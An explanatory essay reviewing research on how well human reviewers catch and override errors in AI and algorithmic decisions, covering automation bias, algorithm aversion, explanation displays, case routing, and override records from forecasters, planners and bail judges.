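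Their sensitivity in these disagreements works out at 0.43, well below the 1.5 of the imaginary officials, though the two figures are not fully comparable because the 0.43 leaves out cases in which the person and the AI agreed. People had some ability to recognise bad advice, but they kept their own answers so often that they would have done better by always accepting the AI's.

### Later evidence on combinations

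*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappears if the 2024 review is limited to studies from 2022 and 2023. An update with data to October 2026 makes it less likely that newer systems or better designs were solving the problem. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier review. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

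The second figure rests on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the human checks covered 30 papers at each stage. Still, two sets of studies with almost no overlap gave results in the same direction. Results were better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, although the studies differed in other ways too. Few reviewers divide the work this way, since they usually check a decision the system has already made in full.

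Another explanation for the losses is that participants had little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study had one session, 30 cases, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. The estimated effect of combining person and system, compared with the better of the two alone, was 0.12 in those conditions and −0.17 in the rest. The difference was clearest where the system also explained its outputs.

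Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, and no experiment assigned feedback at random, so the idea is promising but has little support. It also seems to conflict with Karelaia and Hogarth's finding that seeing outcomes did little to improve people's judgement. Both could be right if it is easier to learn which of two advisers is more reliable than to learn how much weight to give each cue.

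### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough checking, first drew attention in aviation. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), participants performed a simulated flight task with or without a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) reports that the participants were 80 student volunteers and that those who relied on the instruments alone did better. *Automation*, a report on a comparison of the same kind, adds that the aid made people miss events they would otherwise have noticed, but modestly improved their performance on events where it did not fail. Whether such an aid helps overall therefore depends on how often it fails and how serious its failures are.

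A study by Dratsch and colleagues shows that the effect can be strong among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, correct suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
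|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were correct, the groups performed almost equally well, so an audit of only routine cases would have missed the value of experience. The drop from one column to the other overstates the harm from wrong suggestions because it also includes the help from correct ones. The suggestions were also wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which is more often than a hospital would accept from a real product.

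Deference to a recommendation may have little to do with whether it is automated. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a pupil's exercise that had received 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct, and the fair mark was either 8 or 2. Each teacher was randomly told that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI. When the fair mark was 8, teachers' own marks missed it by an average of 1.39 points if the 5 was attributed to a colleague and 1.59 if it was attributed to an AI. The regression estimate of the difference was larger, at 0.30. When the fair mark was 2, the stated source made no clear difference.

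The teachers left almost half of a three-point error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it and had the evidence in front of them. Labelling the mark as AI-generated made them leave more of the error in place only when the mark was too harsh. The official who reviews refusals also looks for overly harsh decisions, and if she resembles the teachers, she will find it harder to overturn one that comes from software. But because every mark in the experiment was wrong, the results cannot show whether the AI label made the teachers worse at telling wrong marks from correct ones or more reluctant to change any mark.

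Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, could separate the two. They had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, some without help and some with recommendations that were right 70 per cent of the time. People who saw a bare recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was present (their criterion, c, was 0.19 lower), but their sensitivity and overall accuracy were not measurably different. An office that tracked only accuracy would have missed this change in the mix of errors. Participants were detecting the theme, so their scores do not measure how well they caught the AI's mistakes.

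### Distrust after seeing errors

The opposite problem is algorithm aversion, in which people avoid a good algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015. In their experiments, which Sele and Chugunova summarise, participants decided whether to use an algorithm's forecasts, and some first saw how it performed. Participants who had not seen its results were indifferent or preferred it, but those who had seen it err tended to avoid it, even though it was the better forecaster. Dietvorst and colleagues suggested that people forgive other people's mistakes more easily than those of algorithms.

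Sele and Chugunova's participants preferred the model even though they knew that it was usually off by 15 percentiles or more. They had only read about its errors, and their alternative was a stranger who was no better, whereas people in the 2015 experiments could choose not to use the algorithm. Aversion may therefore depend on seeing a particular mistake, or on being able to use one's own judgement instead. An official who receives feedback on how each case turned out will also see the software's mistakes. That feedback could teach her when to rely on the software, or put her off using it.

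Automation bias and algorithm aversion can both be forms of response bias. A reviewer with automation bias overrides too rarely and one with algorithm aversion too often, but neither is necessarily worse at recognising errors. This makes it less puzzling that the radiologists followed wrong suggestions while the people in Berger and Analytis's datasets rejected most of the correct advice they disagreed with. The people in those datasets may have done so because they already had their own answers to defend. Consistent with this, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) found in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that people judging defendants with the help of a supposed AI were more affected by wrong support if it came before their own judgement.

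### Rare errors and failing systems

An experiment with doctors gives reason to doubt that asking reviewers to judge first solves the problem. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, to classify 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal. The doctors read that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but its accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50, then zero. Half of the doctors gave their own answer before they saw the AI's.

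The doctors' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Those who judged first did no better overall and did worse in the last block, scoring 52 per cent compared with 65 per cent for the others. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had deteriorated. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said it had become less reliable.

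The doctors overrode the AI too often when it worked well and not often enough when it failed, as the first and last blocks show. In the last block every output was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the doctors' accuracy of 58 per cent is also their hit rate, the share of wrong outputs they overrode. In the first block the AI was right nine times out of ten and the doctors only about eight. They must therefore have overridden at least 9 per cent of its correct outputs (false alarms), or about 16 per cent if their hit rate was the same as in the last block.

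Schlicker and colleagues found that the doctors who judged first lost confidence in their initial answers, even though those answers had not become less accurate. Their confidence fell before their trust in the AI did. They seem to have taken the growing number of disagreements partly as a sign that their own judgment was getting worse. The numbers would not carry over to a clinic, because the AI got worse much faster than it would in most real malfunctions, and in the last block the sound and the picture came from different recordings.

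Most systems in use rarely fail, so the override formula implies that their reviewers should tolerate few false alarms and be slow to override. With a sensitivity of 1.5, a reviewer using the threshold that maximises accuracy catches 43 per cent of errors if a fifth of the outputs are wrong, 24 per cent if a tenth are, and only about 1 per cent if one in a hundred is. An official who confirms nearly every refusal may be responding sensibly to good software, and telling her to pay attention won't help unless she can also get better evidence. If the office regards a missed error as 20 times as bad as a false alarm, she would catch 38 per cent of errors at the best threshold when one output in a hundred is wrong, but she can only aim for that if someone has told her how to weigh the two.

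When errors are rare, people may also look less carefully, which would lower their sensitivity as well as raise their threshold. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI examined CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

Long sessions put a separate strain on reviewers. Norman Mackworth showed in the 1940s that people who watched a dial for occasional small jumps missed more of them after the first half-hour. Gaube and colleagues list lapses of attention and motivation among the things that stop overseers from noticing a cue. But the typical experiment in the 2024 review had 30 cases in one sitting, and Schlicker's doctors could take a break after 20. An official might review 30 files before lunch, so these experiments provide little evidence about how she would handle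 her fiftieth file of the day, or how she would work after six months in which the software has hardly ever been wrong.

### Reviewers who see the same output twice

None of these experiments measured a reviewer's consistency by showing the same case with the same output on two occasions, and such tests seem to be rare. In the closest design, people judge a case alone and then again with advice. Five of the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed come from experiments with this design, as does the half of Schlicker's experiment in which doctors judged cases before seeing the advice.

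This design shows how often people change their answers, but it cannot show why. In the ten datasets, people gave up a correct answer for wrong advice 20 per cent of the time. If they would have changed 8 per cent of their answers on a second look without advice, a good part of what looks like automation bias would be ordinary inconsistency, which a warning about trusting the AI would not reduce. Researchers could measure that part with a comparison group that saw each case twice without advice. To find out whether reviewers override consistently, they would also have to show people each case twice with the output.

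## Experiments that change what the reviewer sees

Most of those experiments gave every advised participant the same display, so they could not test whether reviewers would have done better with more information. Other researchers have varied the display by adding facts about the case, the workings of the system or the evidence behind its answer. The most important question is whether an addition raises reviewers' sensitivity or only moves their threshold for overriding.

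### Clinical history and AI predictions

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) separated case facts from AI advice in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists estimated the probability that patients had various chest conditions. They always had an X-ray and sometimes also had the patient's clinical history, an AI's probabilities, or both. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was trained only on X-rays, so the history gave the radiologists information that the AI lacked. For the correct answers, the researchers averaged the opinions of five experienced chest radiologists and counted a condition as present if the average was above 50 per cent.

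The history helped a little. The radiologists' probabilities missed the experts' yes-or-no answer by 22 percentage points on average, and the history reduced the miss by 4 per cent, or just under one point. Even this may be slightly generous. The five experts had also read the history, so if it misled them and a participant in the same way, the participant's mistake would count as accuracy. (The results held under several other ways of setting the correct answer.)

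Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve radiologists' accuracy on average, although the AI alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of them. It did narrow the gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18 per cent. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI put the probability of a condition below 20 per cent, but less accurate when it put the probability near the middle of the scale. The predictions also made radiologists more accurate if they would otherwise have been unsure, and less accurate if they would have been confident that the condition was absent.

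### How the radiologists combined the AI's estimate with their own

To explain this pattern, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a formula to the radiologists' estimates with and without the AI:

log(final odds) = b·log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d·log(own odds)

Odds are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent, so a probability of 20 per cent gives odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio is the factor by which the AI's prediction should multiply those odds. Someone who followed probability theory exactly would have a b and a d of 1. The radiologists had a d of 0.88 but a b of only 0.26. For example, if a radiologist's own estimate was 20 per cent and the AI's prediction should have multiplied the odds by four, the correct estimate would be 50 per cent, but a radiologist with the estimated weights would say 30 per cent.

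Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, the opposite of automation bias. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also finds it in an experiment where the AI gave a recommendation instead of a probability. Its estimates suggest that people give an AI more weight when they think it is accurate and less when they are confident in their own answer.

The AI's predictions sometimes did harm because the radiologists treated them as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray. Automation neglect, their other mistake, cannot explain the harm, because a person who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist puts a particular patient's chance of having it at 50 per cent, while the AI puts it at 30 per cent. Taken alone, the AI's figure is evidence for the condition,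 because it is three times the usual rate. A radiologist who treats it as independent evidence, and applies the estimated weights, will raise the estimate to 59 per cent. But the AI's lower figure comes from the same image, so it is probably a reason to lower the estimate.

In about 23 per cent of cases, treating the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent moved radiologists in the wrong direction, and seeing the prediction increased their average error by 4 points. In another 25 per cent, the same assumption moved them in the right direction with no risk of overshooting, and their average error fell by almost 10 points. In the remaining cases, where they could overshoot, it rose by 3 points. Weighted by how common the cases were, the three effects almost exactly cancel.

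Telling reviewers what information the software used may not prevent this double counting. The radiologists knew that their AI used only the X-ray, but they still counted the image twice.

Agarwal and colleagues came close to measuring consistency. In one part of their experiment, 33 radiologists judged the same 60 patients four times, with at least two weeks between sessions. But the radiologists had a different combination of patient history and AI predictions each time, so they never judged a patient twice with the same information.

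### Seeing how a model works

Another way to help reviewers is to show them how the system reaches its answers. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, an early and influential set of four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants predicted the prices of New York flats with help from a linear formula. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted price. Some read that the formula used two of the facts and others that it used all eight, and only some could see its weights.

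People who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were best at guessing its predictions, but this did not make them better at using it. On ordinary flats, all groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the formula's price. Those who understood the formula best departed from its price about as much as those who saw a formula with eight inputs and hidden workings.

The more important test for a reviewer used a made-up flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced the flat much too high. People who could see the weights corrected this price less than people who could not. The result held in a second experiment with prices closer to those in the rest of the United States. In both experiments, people who saw all eight facts in the formula and their weights also made the largest errors on ordinary flats, although the researchers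 had not planned that comparison.

The third and fourth experiments suggest that people were overlooking the bathrooms. In the third, participants wrote down their own prices before they learned about the formula, and seeing the weights no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a red warning that a flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning made people move further from the inflated price, and those who could see the weights did about as well as those who could not.

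This remedy looks easy to apply, but the warning appeared only on flats that the formula overpriced, so the experiment could not measure its effect on the false-alarm rate. Software that flagged unusual benefit claims would also flag many that it had decided correctly, and officials might start to override those correct decisions.

### Explanations of individual recommendations

Weights describe a formula in general, but most explanations concern one case, like the note to the official that declared income was £310 below the tax record. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested such explanations in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using three sets of tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI's recommendations did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not improve results further, but it made people more likely to accept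 the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

An explanation that makes reviewers accept more of a system's answers, right or wrong, mainly changes their threshold for accepting an answer, and the value of that change depends on how often the system errs. Suppose software is right in 800 cases out of 1,000, and an explanation makes reviewers accept an additional 5 per cent of both its right and its wrong answers. They will avoid 40 mistaken overrides and miss 10 more errors. Accuracy rises by 3 percentage points, but an office that employs reviewers to catch wrongful refusals will catch fewer of them.

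According to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, the 2024 review of 106 experiments up to 2023 found that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well people and AI did together. Some of these designs could still work, because the finding is an average across all of them. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026), a research group at Northwestern University, describes a newer technique, ILIV-SHAP, that highlights the information in a case that best complements what the person already has.

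### Evidence without a verdict

A typical AI explanation mixes facts, reasoning and a conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) separated these parts in *Human-AI Complementarity* to see which helped. People recruited online judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. For each sentence, an AI assistant had already searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim, and given a verdict and a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none of it.

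The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant was unsure. Its verdicts were right for 60.5 per cent of them, while unassisted people were right 69.3 per cent of the time. Only one display significantly improved on people's unassisted accuracy. Showing people search results and selected quotations, without reasoning or a verdict, raised their accuracy to 73.3 per cent.

The researchers reduced all answers to "accurate" or "inaccurate". A person who was right where the assistant was wrong had therefore in effect overridden it, and the two columns of accuracy below can serve as a hit rate and, subtracted from 100 per cent, a false-alarm rate:

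| What people saw | Accuracy when the assistant was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 71.3% | 61.5% | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 39–44% | 0.8–0.9 | 0.6–0.7 |

The last row is partly an estimate. It assumes that people who saw the reasoning and verdicts were as accurate overall as unassisted people, since Jain and colleagues found no significant difference. (The range is there because the first row implies an unassisted accuracy of about 67 per cent, slightly below the reported 69.3.)

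The quotations made people better at telling the assistant's right answers from its wrong ones. Adding its reasoning and verdicts seems to have undone that gain and made people much more willing to agree with it. This is the pattern Bansal and colleagues found, repeated with a modern language model and a different task. A quotation can help even when the assistant has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, because readers can draw their own. They seem to do this less once they see the assistant's conclusion, which may explain the pattern.

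Leaving out the verdict was not enough on its own. Neither search results without selected quotations nor a "debate" display, in which the assistant argued for both answers, made a clear difference. People may have ignored them. Showing a verdict with a confidence score caused significant over-reliance, but showing the verdict alone did not. The score was usually low on these sentences and fairly well calibrated, so people had an accurate warning but did not use it.

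### Dividing cases between people and software

Jain and colleagues selected the 280 sentences from a larger set of 1,918, using a rule that an office could copy. They ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted answers and took the most common verdict. They defined confidence as the share of the remaining answers that agreed with that verdict, in effect using the assistant's consistency as a guide to its accuracy. If the share was above 62 per cent, the assistant's verdict stood. Otherwise, several people rated the sentence and the majority decided.

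| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone, by majority | 80.6% |
| Assistant alone | 87.7% |
| Divided, with unassisted people | 89.3% |
| Divided, with people who saw search results and quotations | 91.3% |

The override formula explains why the division helps. People who saw the quotations had a hit rate of 64 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 21 per cent. The assistant was wrong about 40 per cent of the time on the referred sentences, so reviewing them would be worthwhile at any false-alarm rate below 42 per cent. If people had checked every sentence with the same two rates, the limit would have been 9 per cent, and they would have introduced more errors than they removed.

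The gain from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent is harder to interpret. The researchers collected the assisted ratings later, and earlier participants could return, so some raters had more practice. When Jain and colleagues later tested more experienced people without assistance, the divided system reached 90.3 per cent, so perhaps half of the two-point gain came from practice. The researchers also chose the 62 per cent cut-off because it worked well on these sentences, so it might do slightly worse on new ones.

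Much of the benefit came from using several people. On the referred sentences, individual raters with quotations were right 75.1 per cent of the time, and the majority was right 84.5 per cent of the time. With one person per sentence, as in most offices, the whole system would have scored about 89.8 per cent. The raters must have disagreed often for the majority to do this much better than individuals, but Jain and colleagues did not measure each rater's consistency.

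Practice also changed which displays were useful. By the last round, unassisted individuals had improved from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent on the full set. The quotations no longer helped on the difficult sentences, and the full display with verdicts and confidence scores made people significantly less accurate than those with no help. A test on newly trained officials could therefore lead an office to buy a display that its experienced staff would do better without.

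Agarwal and colleagues worked out a similar division for X-rays. They used the AI's probability to send each case to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, and weighed the cost of mistakes against the cost of the radiologist's time. When a missed condition cost less than $100, the AI decided almost every case. When it cost much more, radiologists took part in 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they did best without the AI's prediction. If radiologists had correctly combined the prediction with their own reading, many more cases would have gone to radiologists who could see it.

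In both studies, people were most useful where the software was unsure. The studies differ on whether people should see anything from the software in those cases, but the radiologists saw only a number from the AI, while the fact-checkers saw quotations they could judge for themselves.

### Arguments for both answers and guides to research

*Confirmation bias* reports two experiments on more structured help for people who know an AI's answer and suspect it may be wrong. Both used 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT models, which are weak by current standards. The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so that few participants would know the answers. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions in both experiments, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

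In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with the AI and answered again. Half of them first read AI-written arguments for both possible answers. Discussion raised accuracy from about 55 to 71 per cent, still below the 75 per cent they would have scored by always accepting the AI's answer. Those who had read the arguments scored 73 per cent and the others 69, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

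The arguments made people less inclined to follow the AI. On average, people who read them roughly tripled the odds they gave to its answer, while the others raised them fivefold. Those who read the arguments were also more accurate on the questions that the AI got wrong, without a clear loss on the rest. That would be an improvement in sensitivity, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and each person saw only one question that the AI got wrong. The result also fits poorly with that of Jain and colleagues' debate display, which had no clear effect whether the AI was right or wrong.

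The researchers read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer even though the AI was wrong at first. In 20 of them, the AI changed its answer and argued for the right one. In 40 others, people noticed that it contradicted itself, or worked out the answer by asking about the problem in several ways. A reviewer can therefore use a system's inconsistency to find its errors, but this would not work with software that is consistently wrong.

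The second experiment gave people far more time. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They read the AI's answer and its reasons, then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word. Participants with the list were right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for those without it. Among the first 67 participants, the list lowered accuracy by a small but statistically significant amount. The later participants, who had clearer instructions and a bonus for each right answer, showed no such difference.

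Weak questions may be part of the reason, since experts thought only about 40 per cent of them were likely to help. Doing the research also made people in both groups more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. The researchers suspect that people took each confirmed detail as support for the conclusion. This resembles the overconfidence that extra cues produced in racing experts, except that people here had chosen what to look up.

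Another ten people researched the questions without seeing the AI's answer and also averaged 73 per cent. Their scores ranged from 50 to 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with only 4 to 6 points among those who saw the AI's answer. Nobody who saw it matched the two best unassisted scores. With only ten people in the unassisted group, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that seeing the answer moved both good and poor researchers towards the AI's own score of 75 per cent. An office might mistake the resulting uniformity for better decisions.

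### Recommendations with citations to the file

The most favourable result comes from work much like the benefits official's. When someone sued for a debt does not respond, an American court can rule for the creditor by default, after staff have checked that the papers meet the legal requirements. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys spend about four minutes on each case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

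They then built an assistant that checks each requirement, recommends an answer, and highlights the sentence or table in the file that supports it. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, half of them with the assistant. Across seven requirements, accuracy averaged 88.4 per cent without the assistant and 93.7 per cent with it, a relative gain of 6.0 per cent. Students with the assistant also spent 25.9 per cent less time on each requirement.

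This display included verdicts and explanations, which had cancelled the benefit of evidence in Jain and colleagues' experiment. The assistant's accuracy probably accounts for most of the difference. Jain and colleagues' assistant was wrong on 40 per cent of the sentences they showed people, whereas the court assistant was wrong about 7 per cent of the time. Law students who copied its every recommendation would have averaged 92.7 per cent, gaining 4.3 of the 5.3 points without checking anything. The students' own review may have added the remaining point, though it could be due to chance.

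Worledge and colleagues found a few cases in which students accepted wrong recommendations on requirements that unassisted students got right, but the students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. The citations may have helped, because students could check a highlighted payment date in seconds instead of searching 55 pages for it. The time savings were indeed largest for requirements that involved searching the file. But the experiment compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so it cannot separate the effect of the citations from that of the recommendations.

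Two of the requirements show how differently the same assistant can change a reviewer's decisions. One concerns the balance when the original lender wrote off the debt, which the complaint must state and the evidence must support. The other is that the creditor must not request more than the original complaint did. The counts below follow from the reported rates, with 204 reviews in each group:

| Requirement | Students | Defective cases caught | Sound cases wrongly faulted |
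|---|---|---|---|
| Written-off balance | Unassisted | 11 of 14 | 26 of 190 |
| | With the assistant | 12 of 14 | 9 of 190 |
| Amount requested | Unassisted | 11 of 18 | 13 of 186 |
| | With the assistant | 17 of 18 | 18 of 186 |

On the balance requirement, the assistant mostly stopped students from faulting sound cases, and accuracy rose from 86 to 95 per cent. On the amount requested, it helped them catch six more defects but led them to fault five more sound cases, so accuracy hardly changed. A court that looked only at accuracy would conclude that the assistant was useless for checking the amount requested, even though catching those defects could keep debtors from being ordered to pay too much.

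## Records of professionals overriding automated advice

Most people in those experiments saw the same material as the software, and a wrong answer had few consequences for them. At work, people who override software often have information it was not given, and they face the consequences of the decision. Employers' records can show whether such overrides help, provided that someone eventually learns the right answer.

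### Demand planners who adjusted sales forecasts

Sales forecasts are easy to check because actual sales are recorded whatever the planner decided. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four British-based companies: a pharmaceutical firm, a food manufacturer, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. Software predicted each product's sales from its past sales alone. Planners then discussed these forecasts with colleagues from marketing, sales and production, and could change them. The planners knew about upcoming promotions, customers' plans and stock levels, which the software did not use.

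The manufacturers' planners changed 61 to 92 per cent of their forecasts, according to an earlier working paper on the same companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006). The retailer's planners had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week and changed about a tenth of those in the data.

At the three manufacturers, planners' changes to 7,405 forecasts reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points overall. The average error fell from 46.9 to 26.6 per cent of actual sales when planners lowered a forecast, but grew from 29.1 to 39.6 per cent when they raised one.

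Part of the contrast comes from the way the companies measure error. If a product sells 100 units and the forecast was 300, the error is 200 per cent, but if it sells 300 and the forecast was 100, the error is only 67 per cent. A few large overestimates can therefore dominate the average. Even when planners raised forecasts, the median error fell from 20.2 to 17.6 per cent, so a minority of large overestimates probably caused most of the added error.

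Fildes and Goodwin calculate that if the manufacturers had banned upward changes, the gain would have been more than 20 points instead of 3.6. The higher figure seems to cover only the forecasts that planners lowered. Averaged over all 7,405 forecasts, the gain would be about 9 points.

The size of a change mattered as well as its direction. Fildes and colleagues split the changes at the median size for each company and direction, then counted how often actual sales turned out to be on the side of the software's forecast that the planner expected:

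| Change | Manufacturers, smaller changes | Manufacturers, larger changes | Retailer, smaller changes | Retailer, larger changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the forecast | 55% | 74% | 36% | 61% |
| Lowered the forecast | 63% | 79% | 77% | 82% |

The manufacturers' small upward changes improved the forecast little more than half the time. A change reduces the error if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the gap between the forecast and actual sales. For example, if the software forecasts 600 units and 650 sell, any new forecast between 600 and 700 is an improvement. Small changes rarely overshoot by that much, so when they fail, the planner has usually chosen the wrong direction. Large changes overshoot more easily, but they still improved accuracy more on average. The published version of the study, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin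 and colleagues, 2009), reports that smaller changes often damaged accuracy.

Fildes and Goodwin think that planners make a large change only when they have a very good reason, because senior managers may notice if it goes wrong. On this view, a confirmed promotion is rather like Meehl's broken leg. If this is right, a company would gain nothing by telling planners to make bigger changes, because the size of a change only reflects how good the evidence for it was. The benefits official can only grant or refuse the claim, so if she acts on the kind of weak suspicion that leads a planner to add 2 per cent, she reverses the whole decision.

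Upward changes by the retailer's planners doubled the average error, from 32 to 65 per cent. But Fildes and Goodwin found that many of these planners were estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which they also called a forecast, rather than predicting sales. Overrides can look worse than they are when they are evaluated against a goal the reviewer did not have.

The planners did have information that the software lacked, but they did not always use it. In meetings they studied the latest movements in the sales graphs, which the software already had, and found explanations for swings that were probably random. A consultant also told Fildes and Goodwin that people change more of the forecasts that come up early in a meeting, then tire and accept the later ones with little scrutiny. If so, the planners were inconsistent, because whether they changed a forecast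 depended partly on when it came up.

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025) found less encouraging results in a larger study, *Forecast value added in demand planning*, which analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. There was only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the algorithm lacked, and they seemed to respond instead to irrelevant or less useful cues. Large downward adjustments still tended to help.

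### Weather forecasters who changed computer guidance

Weather forecasters also learn quickly whether they were right. Novak, Bailey and colleagues (2014), in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center*, checked several years of forecasts from a US government centre in Maryland. The centre's forecasters predicted daily maximum temperatures three to seven days ahead. They started from a statistical product that corrects an American weather model for local conditions, and could edit its figures for 448 places across the country.

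In 2012, forecasters' small changes to this guidance reduced the average error by about 5 per cent. Temperature changes of at least 8°F (4.4°C), which they seldom made, reduced it by nearly 15 per cent. The demand planners' large, infrequent changes also brought the greatest gains.

The forecasters did less well against the best software. They could see several other weather models, including a strong European one, and since 2004 had used a tool that let them weight each model. They therefore had information that the statistical product lacked. But for days five to seven, the average of many runs of the European model, after software corrected it for the model's usual errors, was significantly more accurate than the forecasters.

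The results for rain were similar. Over two decades, the forecasters scored 20 to 40 per cent better than two American models at predicting where at least an inch would fall the next day. But in 2012 their scores were statistically level with those of an automatic blend of models, which was ready an hour earlier. The scores were also level for falls of three inches or more, where one might expect experience to matter most.

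Much of what looked like human expertise may therefore have come from consulting more than one model, which software can also do. An office that compares its reviewers only with its current software could likewise overestimate their expertise. If the benefits official beats the software because she checks a payroll database, the office could connect the software to that database.

These comparisons cover 2012, and Novak and colleagues expected automatic guidance to keep improving. The researchers did not test whether forecasters could beat the best temperature guidance on the few days when an unusual forecast matters most, such as before a killing frost. They noted that the forecasters' lead over the European model in predicting rain had nearly doubled in five years, and suggested that forecasters were learning when to depart from the model.

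### Outcomes that nobody sees

Anyone can check a weather forecast against the weather, but a bail judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed. If the judge releases a defendant before trial, the court learns whether that person returns for the hearing, but it cannot learn whether a detained defendant would have returned. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects many records of overrides. An employer does not see how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, and a benefits office may never learn that a refused claimant who did not appeal was eligible.

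An analyst can estimate how many detained defendants would have returned to court by assuming they would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics, but the estimate will be too high if judges used unrecorded information to detain the less reliable ones. Suppose 1,000 defendants have the same age, charge and criminal record. Judges detain 200 of them, and 80 of the 800 they release (10 per cent) fail to return. Applying the same rate to the detained group implies that 180 of them would have come back. The records don't show whether what the judges saw in court helped them identify less reliable defendants. If it did, perhaps 40 per cent of the detained group would have failed to return, and the correct number is 120. If the judges were reacting only to a defendant's manner, 180 may be right.

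Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review how studies of judges have handled this. They also describe a second difficulty, similar to the one with the retailer's planners. A sentence may reflect what the judge thinks the offender deserves as well as the risk of another crime, so a judge who departs from a risk score may not be making a prediction.

### Bail judges

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with both difficulties in a 2018 study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. They chose bail decisions in a place where the law requires judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will flee or be arrested again. They also made use of the random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others.

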